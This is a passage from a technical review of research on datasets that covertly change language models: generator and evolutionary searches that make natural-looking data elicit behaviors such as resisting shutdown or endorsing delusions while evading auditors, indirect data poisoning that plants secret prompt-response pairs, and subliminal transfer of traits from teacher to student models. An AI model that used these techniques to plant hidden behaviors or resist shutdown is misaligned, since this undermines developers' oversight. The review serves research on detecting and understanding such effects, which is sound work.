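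Training for only one step during the search may also have contributed to the decline. With LoRA's usual starting values, one of the two thin matrices in each addition is all zeros, and the first step changes only that matrix. The rewards therefore do not reflect how the two matrices change together later. Ye and colleagues did not test which of these differences caused the decline.

Choosing the generator from the best round limited the damage but introduced a smaller problem. The highest score was partly luck, because each round's score was an average over only three datasets. When Ye and colleagues drew 256 new datasets from each chosen generator, the average score was lower for every behavior.

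### Three methods without metagradients

The evolutionary search worked on short descriptions of datasets. Each description gave a topic, a style and a few requirements, and a language model wrote 150 examples from it. Half of the initial descriptions came from a model that was given the target behavior and proposed an unrelated cover topic. The other half described ordinary assistant topics, such as household budgeting, without reference to the behavior. In each generation, the program kept the best descriptions and replaced the rest with edited versions of successful ones.

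The program ranked descriptions by fitness:

fitness = benignness^0.8 × elicitation^0.2

Benignness combines three judges' scores for how natural the data looks and how unexpected the effect would be. A 10% increase in benignness raises fitness by about 8%, compared with about 2% for the same increase in elicitation. Ye and colleagues weighted benignness more heavily because it was harder to improve.

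Small edits were important to the search. When a language model rewrote descriptions freely, the correlation between a description's fitness and its edited version's fitness was only 0.03, so the search was close to random. Restricting the model to one small edit raised the correlation to 0.24. Also telling it not to add content typical of the behavior's subject and not to base edits on theories of how training works raised the correlation to 0.36.

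The evolutionary search needs no derivative, so it can use the real elicitation score, but doing so takes far more computation than DPG. The search required fine-tuning models on about 190,000 datasets, or roughly 24,000 per behavior. DPG needed 100 single training steps per behavior and about 30 full fine-tuning runs to compare its generators.

The remaining methods rely on a teacher, a model instructed to hold the target trait. In phantom transfer, the teacher answers tens of thousands of ordinary prompts, and filters remove every answer that seems to hint at the trait. Ye and colleagues ran this method with and without an instruction to answer as briefly as possible. Logit-linear selection, from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, instead picks existing examples whose answers become more probable when the teacher has the trait.

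### From 9,119 candidates to 6,575 datasets

A search can exploit the quirks of its judges, so Ye and colleagues used different models for the final scores. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, judged datasets during the search. Claude Opus 4.8 and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 judged the candidates afterward. The two elicitation judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96 across all candidates.

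| Source | Candidates | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | 2,967 | 2,235 | 75% |
| DPG | 2,048 | 882 | 43% |
| Teacher, brief answers | 2,048 | 1,634 | 80% |
| Teacher, any length | 2,048 | 1,820 | 89% |
| Selection | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Total | 9,119 | 6,575 | 72% |

Comparing the methods by these shares is unfair because the evolution candidates had already passed the Gemma judge's floor during the search, while the DPG datasets had not yet been tested individually. Of the 1,166 DPG datasets eliminated, 775 failed this floor.

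The final collection, DSSE-1, has 517 to 1,279 datasets for each behavior. Excluding the longer teacher answers, fewer than one example in 200 has a near-duplicate in another dataset made with the same method for the same behavior. Many datasets have naturalness ratings as high as those of random samples from Tulu 3.

The effects are often small. For each of the eight behaviors, Ye and colleagues print the most natural dataset that all three auditors missed and that still produced several clear examples of the behavior. All eight datasets came from the evolutionary search.

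| Target behavior | Content of the dataset | Elicitation score | Answers above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring academia | Detailed advice on cooking, repairs, pets and travel | 0.090 | 15 of 81 |
| Losing composure | Everyday questions about plants, coworkers and closets | 0.059 | 11 of 80 |
| Living in the past | Very short household and travel tips | 0.030 | 6 of 81 |

In a reply to a policy graduate, the model trained on the first dataset wrote that a professorship usually has more impact than a think-tank job. After training on the second, the model responded to an insult with seven apologies in a row. The model trained on household tips dated the present to "around 1892" in one answer and to the 1950s in another. But in each case, more than 80% of the answers showed no sign of the behavior.

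### What ordinary fine-tuning does

A higher score than the original model's does not prove that something special about the dataset caused the behavior, because almost any fine-tuning may have the same effect. For example, the original Qwen model often answers questions about being shut down with disclaimers or stock refusals. Ye and colleagues believe that fine-tuning makes it more willing to engage with these questions, and some of the resulting answers count as resisting shutdown.

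They found that ordinary training data could score above the floor for some behaviors, so they released a second collection, DSSE-1.1, with a stricter rule. For each behavior, they fine-tuned 40 models on random sets of 150 Tulu 3 examples. A dataset must now score above both the original model's floor and the average of these 40 models plus three standard deviations. For example, if the 40 models averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the second threshold would be 0.08. The requirement of three answers above 0 still applies.

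DSSE-1.1 also has revised scoring instructions, a newer judge (Claude Opus 5.5) and ten more behaviors, such as flirting with users and explaining the world as if the Earth were flat. It contains 6,915 datasets for 18 behaviors, about 384 per behavior, down from 822 in DSSE-1. The stricter rule is only one possible cause of this drop, because the data for the new behaviors came only from the evolutionary search.

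The new threshold accounts better for the general effects of fine-tuning, but it uses only one kind of ordinary data, and answers in a different style might change the model differently. A closer control for a DPG dataset would be to have the untrained generator rewrite the same questions. The early experiment on academic careers used this control, and DPG roughly tripled the score.

Some effects also disappear when the training is repeated. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen again on 540 evolution datasets from DSSE-1.1, 30 for each behavior. Only 66% passed the stricter rule again, and 75% passed the original model's floor. The datasets that failed mostly had lower scores to begin with, as one would expect if some had passed by luck. The final judge could not correct for such luck because it scored answers saved during the search instead of answers from a new training run. However, the old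 and new scores had a correlation of 0.96, so most of the differences between datasets are real.

In the same experiment, 96% of the datasets that produced their target behavior again also produced at least one of the other 17 behaviors, and the average was four. The most common were resisting shutdown (71% of datasets), endorsing a user's delusions (68%) and urging faster AI development (56%). Excluding these three, 84% of the datasets still produced at least one behavior besides their target.

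### Transfer to other models

To test whether the effects depend on Qwen3-1.7B, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models on the datasets: two small Llama 3.2 models and three larger Qwen3 models. They counted a dataset as transferring if the behavior rose above the new model's floor. Of the DSSE-1 datasets, 72% transferred to all five models, more than 90% to the Llama models, and 82% to the largest Qwen model, which has 14 billion parameters.

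The most surprising datasets transferred less often. Of the datasets whose effects the multiple-choice auditors predicted correctly, 84% worked on all five models, compared with 53% of those that all three auditors missed. This may be because predictable datasets contain hints that any model can learn from, while surprising ones depend more on particular features of Qwen3-1.7B.

The transfer rates probably overstate the effects specific to each dataset. The test used the original floors, without the control for ordinary data, and did not require three answers above 0. If a model never shows a behavior before training, one weak instance of it afterward counts as transfer. The 72% figure is also hard to reconcile with the later retraining experiment, where only 75% of datasets exceeded the floor in one new run on the same model, though the two experiments used different collections and judges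 and so are not directly comparable. Fine-tuning the five models on ordinary data would show how much of the transfer comes from fine-tuning in general.

Effects from random numbers seem to depend much more on the model. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models to continue lists of random numbers. They estimated how much training on each number would push a model toward naming one favorite animal instead of another, which is similar to the comparison in Φ. Leaving selected numbers out of the loss changed which animal the trained model named. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between versions of one model trained with different random seeds. Ordinary sentences may transfer better because different models represent their meaning and style in similar ways.

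### Who can predict the effect

All three multiple-choice auditors missed the target for 20% of the datasets in DSSE-1. Three independent random guesses among eight behaviors would all miss about 67% of the time, so the auditors could usually find a clue in the data. In the open-ended test, the auditor suggested nothing like the target for 19% of the datasets. Apart from the four datasets made by selection, every auditor found the target hardest to identify in the datasets made by DPG, although DPG included no reward for fooling auditors.

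In some of these misses, the auditor correctly predicted a different side effect. All three auditors missed the target for 44% of the datasets in the DSSE-1.1 sample. When Ye and colleagues counted a prediction of any behavior that the dataset produced as correct, the figure fell to 28%.

In another test, 25 machine-learning researchers, mostly PhD students, read eight datasets and chose one of the eight behaviors for each. A ninth dataset openly showed its behavior, to check that the researchers were paying attention. Four failed this check, leaving 21 researchers and 168 predictions. The researchers typically spent 2.6 minutes on a dataset.

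The researchers were right in 63% of the trials, and random guessing would have been right in 50%. Ye and colleagues had planned to accept only the target behavior, one of eight options, which would have put chance at 12.5%. After the study, they found that many datasets produce several behaviors, so they fine-tuned two new models on each of the study's 64 datasets and also accepted every behavior that appeared in both. On average, this made about four of the eight options correct, which raised chance to 50%.

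GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three auditors, was right in 86% of its 192 trials on the same datasets. That includes the 57% of trials in which it named the target and another 23% in which it answered "resisting shutdown" when this was a side effect and not the target. Of the 64 datasets, 43 produced resistance to shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer would have been right at least 67% of the time, more often than the researchers were.

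The original scoring gives a clearer comparison because a common side effect doesn't help there. Under that scoring, the researchers were right in 21% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 57%, so the model's advantage is real. The researchers did only slightly better than chance under either method. Neither figure estimates accuracy on the whole collection, because the study used equal numbers of datasets that none, one, two or all three of the auditors had identified.

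The researchers' judgments matched the automatic scores to some extent. Their accuracy was 24 percentage points above chance on the datasets that all three auditors had identified, but 5 points above chance on those that all three had missed. They were also more surprised when they learned the true effects of the missed datasets, with an average rating of 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.7 for the identified ones. On naturalness, they agreed with the judge on 54% of the pairs, disagreed on 23% and rated the rest as equally natural.

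Larger auditors were not consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate on data from the teacher methods, but a smaller version did better on data from DPG and the evolutionary search. Transluce, the organization behind the collection, published *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction* two days later, on November 6, 2026, according to its *Research* page.

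## Teaching a secret string that the data never contains

In the UUID experiment, the generator lowered a model's loss on a string by writing the string itself. Indirect data poisoning instead teaches a model to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, even though the pair never appears in the training data. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) did this with small language models trained from scratch. Fewer than five in every 100,000 training tokens came from planted texts.

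The aim was to help dataset owners prove that a developer had used their data. An owner could plant the secret itself in the data, as a canary, and later check whether a model repeats it, but a developer can block any output that matches the training data. If the secret is missing from the data, an output filter has nothing to match. Another approach, membership inference, uses a model's predictions to infer whether it trained on a given text, but it performs close to chance on large language models and gives no guarantee about the rate of false accusations.

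### Text with the same effect as the secret

The secret consists of 256 random tokens as the prompt and one, five or ten random tokens as the response. Training on this pair would produce a certain gradient, so the search looks for other texts whose gradients add up to nearly the same direction. Let g_s be the gradient of the loss on the secret response, and let g_1 to g_n be the gradients of the planted texts. The objective is to

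maximize cos(g_s, g_1 + … + g_n)

The cosine of two gradients is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In this example with invented values, the model has two weights:

| Training text | Gradient | Cosine with the secret's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Secret prompt and response | (0.3, 0.4) | 1 |
| Text A | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.78 |
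| Text B | (−0.1, 0.3) | 0.57 |
| Texts A and B together | (0.3, 0.4) | 1 |
| Text C | (0.4, −0.3) | 0 |

One SGD step on A and B changes the weights exactly as a step on the secret would. With a learning rate of 0.1, this step lowers the loss on the secret by about 0.1 × (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.025. A step on C moves the weights just as far but barely affects that loss.

If Φ is the negative of the loss on the secret, this objective differs from the one-step SGD score mainly in ignoring gradient lengths.

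The search starts from random tokens. Since a token can't change gradually, Bouaziz and colleagues replace each one with a weighted mixture of tokens, adjust the mixtures to raise the cosine, and then sample real tokens from them.

The output-layer gradient suggests that the resulting texts should contain tokens from the secret response. To learn the response, the model must give the response's tokens higher scores after the secret prompt. A text can imitate this effect by placing the same tokens after other words that produce similar hidden states. The planted texts that Bouaziz and colleagues print fit this explanation. They are jumbles of words in which pieces of the secret response recur, sometimes three tokens in a row.

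These samples contradict the paper's statement that the planted texts share no sequence of tokens with the secret. The full prompt and response are still missing from the texts, so the model does learn a pairing that the data doesn't contain. But someone who knew the response could find traces of it in the data.

### Results in models trained from scratch

Bouaziz and colleagues used models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Their training corpus combined educational web pages with synthetic textbooks. For each secret, they made 64 texts of 256 tokens using a model that had already trained on at least 20 billion tokens. They scattered copies of these texts through the corpus until the copies made up 0.003% of its tokens, then trained a new model on the corpus from different starting weights. The two smaller models trained on 5 billion tokens and the largest on 10 billion.

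With five-token responses, 20% of the response tokens were among the smallest model's 20 most probable predictions, compared with 80% for the middle model and 100% for the largest. These percentages stayed the same after fine-tuning on another billion tokens of clean text.

That this worked at all is surprising, because the search matched gradients in one finished model, while the new model's weights changed over about 9,500 training steps. The objective also ignores Adam's rescaling, and DPG with SGD-based scores never produced any part of the UUID. This search may have done better because it adjusts each text directly, whereas DPG improves only when its generator samples a better text.

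The amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the corpus. In another test with the 360-million-parameter model, Bouaziz and colleagues kept about 150,000 planted tokens and enlarged the corpus:

| Corpus size | Planted share | Response tokens in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion tokens | 0.003% | 25% |
| 10 billion tokens | 0.0015% | 25% |
| 20 billion tokens | 0.00075% | 20% |

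The 25% in the first row is far below the 80% that a model of the same size reached earlier with the same corpus size and planted share. This test used only one secret, and some secrets may be much harder to teach than others.

The planted texts did not clearly damage the models' general abilities. On a set of easy science questions, the 360-million-parameter model scored 60.7% without them and 60.6–60.7% with them. The largest drop on any benchmark was 2.4 percentage points, and other scores rose by similar amounts. The MMLU benchmark could hardly have revealed any damage, because even the clean models scored about 24% on its four-option questions, no better than guessing.

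### How a few tokens become strong evidence

To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether the first response token is among the model's ℓ most probable next tokens. The owner then adds the correct token to the prompt and checks the next one. The owner doesn't need the model's weights or exact probabilities, and some commercial services show users the 20 most probable tokens.

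The owner drew each response token at random from a vocabulary of V = 49,136 tokens. A model that never trained on the planted texts therefore has a chance of q = ℓ/V of including it, whatever the model predicts. For ℓ = 20, that is about 1 in 2,457. The p-value, the probability of getting at least k of n tokens right by chance, is

p = sum from j = k to n of C(n, j) q^j (1 − q)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tokens from n. For example, there are six ways to choose two tokens from four, so the probability of at least two hits with ℓ = 20 is about 6 × (20/49,136)², or one in a million.

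| Hits among four tokens | p-value for ℓ = 10 | p-value for ℓ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

For the 360-million-parameter model and four one-token secrets, Bouaziz and colleagues report p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁴, which corresponds to four hits. The best result came from the largest model, with four secrets of five tokens each. The abstract gives it as p < 10⁻⁵⁵, though the exact value is 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵, just above that limit. It matches 17 hits among 20 tokens with ℓ = 19:

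1,140 × (19/49,136)¹⁷ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵⁵

If the researchers chose the best of 20 possible values of ℓ after seeing the results, a standard correction would multiply the p-value by 20, which would still leave it negligible.

The test limits false accusations without assuming anything about how normal models behave. The guarantee holds only if the owner chooses the secret before seeing the model's predictions. Otherwise, the owner could pick a response that the model already gives.

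A tiny p-value shows that the model learned from the planted texts, but not where the developer got them. Bouaziz and colleagues got the same hit rates when they mixed the texts into a different dataset. If the test fails, the developer may still have used the original dataset, because a filter may have removed the planted texts before training.

The p-values can also make small differences between models look large. When the 135-million-parameter model was trained on texts made with the small, middle and large models, the p-values for ℓ = 10 were 8 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which correspond to one, two and three hits among four secrets. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that texts made with larger models work better on smaller ones, but each step in this comparison is a difference of only one hit.

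The texts also affected a model with a different tokenizer, Llama 3's. On average, the model ranked 59% of the response tokens among its top 20 predictions. The guarantee doesn't apply to this model, however, because a response drawn uniformly at random from one vocabulary is no longer uniformly random after conversion to another.

### The earlier version for images

The method and the test come from earlier work on image classifiers. In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) named the method after the chemical markers that manufacturers add to materials to trace them. Their secrets, or keys, were images of random noise with randomly chosen labels. They slightly altered 0.1% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, so that the photographs' gradients resembled those of the keys. They left the photographs' labels unchanged and never put the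 keys in the dataset.

Four new classifiers trained on the altered dataset placed the correct label in their top ten for an average of 8.75 of the ten keys. Their average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 64.2%, the same as without the alterations. The probability that a classifier not trained on the altered photographs would get nine of the ten keys right by the same top-ten measure is about 10⁻¹⁷.

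Bouaziz and colleagues combined the four results into a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, assuming the results were independent. This probably overstates the evidence, since all four classifiers used the same keys and similar classifiers may respond to noise in similar ways. But a single classifier's result is already convincing on its own.

The effect was much weaker when the training setup changed. When the owner and the developer used different random alterations of the images during training, such as different crops, the average fell from 8.75 keys to 3.25 or 1.5, depending on who used which. When they also used different families of classifier, the developer's classifier usually matched about one key in ten, a result that an unrelated classifier would produce about 10% of the time.

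### Editing documents that are already there

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, edited existing training examples instead of adding new ones. They used a version of the influence function that estimates the effect of changing an example's content instead of its weight. If an edit changes the example's gradient by Δg, the target metric changes by approximately

−∇Φ · H⁻¹Δg

They selected the 100 examples with the most useful influence scores, searched for small edits that would raise Φ, and repeated only the last part of training with the edited examples. They tested this on three kinds of model:

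| Model | Examples edited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 100 of 45,000 images | The chosen label's probability rose in all 2,000 runs, by 23 percentage points on average |
| Cipher model, 4.8 million parameters | 100 of 30,000 ciphers | The chosen wrong answer became more likely, but the model still strongly preferred the correct one in the printed example |
| Story model, 8 million parameters | 100 of 2.12 million stories | The chosen animal overtook the correct one at about 0.1% of positions |

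For the image classifier, the chosen label was the top prediction in 10% of runs before the edits and 37% afterward. The starting figure was 10% because the researchers tried all ten labels for each test image, and one of them was always the original prediction. In the other 1,800 runs, the edits changed the top prediction to the chosen label 547 times, or 30%. Adding 100 copies of the test image with the wrong label usually had a stronger effect, but someone inspecting the data could easily find those copies.

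The cipher model learned to shift letters by a given number of places in the alphabet. The edits slightly changed the numbers that represent each token inside the model, so they do not correspond to any text an attacker could publish. They mostly raised the probability of mistakes that the model already had some chance of making.

The story experiment changed actual tokens in the stories, about 19 per story, or 10% of its length. Rosser and colleagues tried to make the model predict one animal where it would normally predict another. The chosen animal gained more probability than eight other animals did, so the edits had a specific effect, but they rarely changed the top prediction. In the printed example, the goal was for the model to predict "cat" instead of "bee", yet the search removed "cat" from a story and inserted "bee" and "hive", so a reader would probably guess the opposite goal.

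Longer retraining also weakened the effect in the image classifier. Rosser and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good evidence that their edits would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning.

Larger edits can work in language models if they openly show the desired behavior, but then anyone who reads the edited examples can see what they teach. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four models with one to seven billion parameters. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects on how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Replacing the responses with refusals consistently raised that rate, and by more than doing the same to random examples. Influence functions can therefore find examples worth rewriting even when deleting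 or reweighting them has little effect.

### Planted texts, edits and generators

The methods differ in how much they can change and how much they need to know about the target model.

| | Planted texts | Edited documents | DPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | The tokens of a fixed set of new texts | Parts of existing examples | The weights of a generator |
| Access during the search | A similar model's weights | A similar model's weights and a sample of its training data | The target model's weights and training procedure |
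| How the text looks | Jumbled words | Mostly unchanged, with some odd substitutions | From mostly fluent paraphrases to gibberish |
| Effect on other models | Works across three sizes and partly with another tokenizer | Weak between two kinds of image classifier, with no test between language models | Spanish stories help a closely related model, but nobody has tested the pictures |

*Winter Soldier* repeated a fixed set of texts to reach the required amount, whereas a trained generator can keep writing new examples. Removing duplicates would reduce that amount, and Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the model would still learn the secret. Editing existing documents avoids the need for new text but gives the search far fewer possible texts to choose from.

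The planted texts are also easy to recognize as poor training data. An automatic quality classifier labeled all of them low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues report an average perplexity of 8.6 and suggest filtering by perplexity, but that would be normal for English text. The figure may instead be the average loss, in which case the perplexity would be about 5,400 and the texts would be easy to filter.

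Planted web pages can affect a model only if they survive the developer's data processing, including these filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces HALFLIFE, a method for measuring how much planted content remains after web crawling, text extraction and filtering. The 0.003% in *Winter Soldier* is the share that reached the model, so an owner whose texts had to pass such filters would need to plant more texts or make them read more naturally.

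## Traits that pass from teacher to student without any search

Subliminal learning, unlike DPG and indirect data poisoning, does not require a search for text with a hidden effect. A teacher model with some trait writes text about something else, and a student trained on that text acquires the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and a journal version appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

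### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

The main experiment has four stages, which later researchers have mostly kept:

1. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, tells the teacher that it loves an animal, such as the owl.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
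4. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on the remaining answers with SFT. It never sees the system prompt.

The researchers then ask the student to name its favorite animal, wording the question in many ways. Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, report a success rate of 60% for owls with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Open models are less reliable. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, Zur and colleagues count seven successes among the 18 animals that Cloud and colleagues tried. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, count only four: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. The two papers probably used different thresholds for success.

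*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original experiments also worked when the teacher generated code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers, and when it had acquired the trait through fine-tuning rather than a prompt.

Several controls suggest that the trait does not pass through a meaning in the numbers that the filter missed. For example, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, recount that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, although it kept every nine. Language models that read the data could not name the trait, and showing a model the numbers in its prompt did not reveal it either. The effect also mostly disappears when the student comes from a different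 base model, though any model that has read enough English should be able to associate cats with nines.

Another control uses no language. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it with a small network that has 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognize handwritten digits, and its training loss uses only the first ten outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on pictures of random noise. It never trains on a digit or a label. Over 100 runs, the student recognized an average of 55% of test digits (range 26% to 76%), where guessing would give 10%.

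### Why imitation moves the student toward the trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this result for one small step. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ the change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, such as an image of random noise, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, evaluated at θ₀. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ.

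The student trains to reduce half the squared difference between the outputs. At θ₀, the gradient of this loss is −JᵀJΔ. One SGD step with learning rate η therefore changes the student's weights by

δ = η JᵀJΔ

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, call this the core of the theorem. Multiplying by Δ shows how far the student follows the teacher:

Δ · δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. Now suppose that the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step, Δ = −ε∇L, where L is the loss on examples of the trait. To a first approximation, the student's step changes its own loss on those examples by

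∇L · δ = −(η/ε) |JΔ|²

The student's loss on the trait falls or stays the same, whatever the input was about.

A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Both start at 0, and the model's score for "owl" is a + b. One training step raises both of the teacher's weights to 0.1. The table shows what happens when the student imitates one number-related output with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Output to imitate | Teacher's change in it | Change in the student's weights | Change in the student's "owl" score |
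|---|---|---|---|
| 2a − b | +0.1 | (+0.02, −0.01) | +0.01 |
| b − 3a | −0.2 | (+0.06, −0.02) | +0.04 |
| a − b | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The student's "owl" score never falls, even though the teacher's output rises in one case and drops in another. The sign cancels because the same derivatives determine both how the teacher's output changes with its weights and how the student's weights change to match that output. A student with a different base model has different derivatives, so the sign may not cancel. If its output were b − 2a, training it to match the teacher's rise of 0.1 would change its weights by (−0.02, +0.01) and lower its "owl" score.

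The third row shows a limit of the theorem, which allows the effect to be zero. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to explain why the number of meaningless outputs matters in the digit experiment. Each output adds a row to J, so more outputs reveal more of the teacher's change. Zhang and Chen tested a narrower channel, using networks that classified both digits and clothing. The teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student copied only its digit scores on pictures of digits. A small simple network passed on about 41% of the confusion, but convolutional networks, which are common for images, passed on almost none.

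The theorem also leaves out several features of the language experiments:

- An SFT student sees sampled tokens instead of the teacher's full probabilities. Averaged over endless samples, its first step has the same form as δ, with another matrix that can't reverse the direction. A finite dataset adds noise, and the filter changes the sample.
- Adam rescales each weight's step, which removes the guarantee. In the first row of the table, Adam's first step would move both weights by the same amount in opposite directions, leaving the "owl" score unchanged.
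- A teacher with a system prompt has exactly the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero. The theorem applies to the owl experiment only if the prompt acts like some small change in the weights.
- Real training takes many steps, and J changes along the way.

Kitkana and Arora examined the last problem in the digit network. At each step, they compared the gradient for imitating the teacher with the gradient for recognizing digits. The two agreed in direction on 78% of steps, but only weakly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed the small part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, but the student learned the meaningless outputs just as well as before. At least in this network, the whole effect comes from a very weak alignment that persists through training.

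### Linked tokens and revealing tokens

For language models, researchers have proposed several more specific explanations. Zur and colleagues propose that the trait passes through the output layer, which has one row per token. There are far more tokens than numbers in the hidden state, so some rows must overlap, and raising the score of one token raises the score of another. They call such tokens entangled, and "owl" and "087" are an example in Qwen2.5-7B. A teacher with a preference for owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" would become slightly more likely to say "owl".

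Without any training, telling Qwen in its system prompt that it loves the number 23 raised the share of answers naming the cat as its favorite animal from 1% to 90%. This kind of prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also unusually common in that animal's training data.

This shows that such links exist, but not that subliminal learning needs them. Shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, which should not happen if particular numbers carried the trait. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) found that traits still passed to the student without entangled tokens. Traits also passed when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, so students do not need to see the teacher's rare choices. Rare tokens may still help, since Zur and colleagues cut the success rate for owls from 60% to about 28% by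 blocking tokens with a probability below 5%.

Schrodi and colleagues instead propose that the trait passes through divergence tokens, which are the tokens at the roughly 5–18% of positions in a list where a teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats would write different digits. Computing the loss only at these positions still transferred the trait, while computing it only at the other positions transferred little or nothing. Teachers with other preferences serve only to identify the positions, and the student never trains on their text.

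This is the best evidence about where in the data the signal lies. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found a similar concentration by instead measuring how much a trait prompt changed the probability of each token in a teacher's answers. On average, the five most affected tokens accounted for 67% of the total change for a preference for owls, and 71% for malicious answers. Knowing which positions matter does not explain how a few unexpected digits make a student like owls.

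### A steering vector copied into the student

Blank and colleagues propose a mechanism based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a program adds to a model's hidden state while the model runs, to push its behavior in some direction. To estimate the effect of the teacher's system prompt, they averaged the hidden state over many number prompts, once with the trait prompt and once with a neutral one, and took the difference between the two averages. They estimated what the student had learned in the same way, by comparing its hidden states before and after training.

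The two vectors became increasingly similar during training. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1. Blank and colleagues then intervened at both ends:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the vector from the prompted teacher while it writes | Its data transfers almost none of the trait |
| Add the vector to a teacher without the trait prompt | Its data transfers the trait |
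| Undo the student's change along its learned vector | More than half of the trait-related behavior disappears |
| Add the student's vector to the untrained model | The model shows the trait without any training |

The account also predicts which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, a preference tended to pass more strongly if adding the animal's vector directly could make the original model name that animal (rank correlation 0.75). For four animals, including the giraffe and the frog, neither training on the teacher's data nor adding the vector worked. Students also learned random vectors with no recognizable meaning, which suggests that animal preferences are one case of a more general kind of copying.

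This explains transfer from prompted teachers, which the theorem does not cover, because the prompt acts like a small change inside the model and the student learns to reproduce it. It also explains why transfer fails across base models, since a vector's side effects on number lists differ from one model to another. But the vector does not explain the whole effect. Undoing it left a substantial part of the trait in place, and Blank and colleagues say that adding it to Qwen did not fully reproduce the preference for cats.

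A student needs a lot of text to learn the vector from number lists. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, gave the teacher a known vector and checked how well a student could recover it. The first gradient pointed in a very different direction from the vector. The same distortion appears in the toy table, where the teacher's weights moved by (0.1, 0.1) but the student's first step was (0.02, −0.01). The student first recovers the parts of the vector that strongly affect its outputs, and needs many more examples to separate the weaker parts from noise. New answers to old prompts helped as much as new prompts did.

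### How much depends on LoRA

Blank and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all the weights or when they used plain SGD. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students with LoRA additions of different ranks, where a higher rank means more trainable values. With a teacher that loves wolves, the share of answers mentioning wolves was 8.9% before training, 21% after training at rank 8, 50% at rank 32, and 10% at rank 512. Training all the weights had no effect.

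The system prompt mattered even more. Students at rank 8 mentioned wolves in 98% of answers when the system prompt identified the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, but in 0.9% when only the training prompt did so and the test used Qwen's default prompt. In students trained with the default prompt, Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by switching the LoRA additions on only while the model processed the word "Qwen", and removed most of it by switching them off only at that word.

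These results limit the steering-vector account but do not contradict it. A student may learn to add the vector when its input contains words that were present throughout training, which would explain why the preference fades when those words are missing. Nief and colleagues also found that a single direction in the learned LoRA matrices was enough to recover most of the effect at ranks below 64, as would be expected if the student were copying one vector. The active part of the model was in its early layers, which agrees with Schrodi and colleagues' finding that training just one early layer can transfer a trait.

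The claim about rank is weaker because Nief and colleagues compared ranks at a single learning rate. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the best learning rate depends on the rank under the usual LoRA settings, and tunes it separately for each rank. Without such tuning, a rank can look ineffective because its learning rate is poorly chosen.

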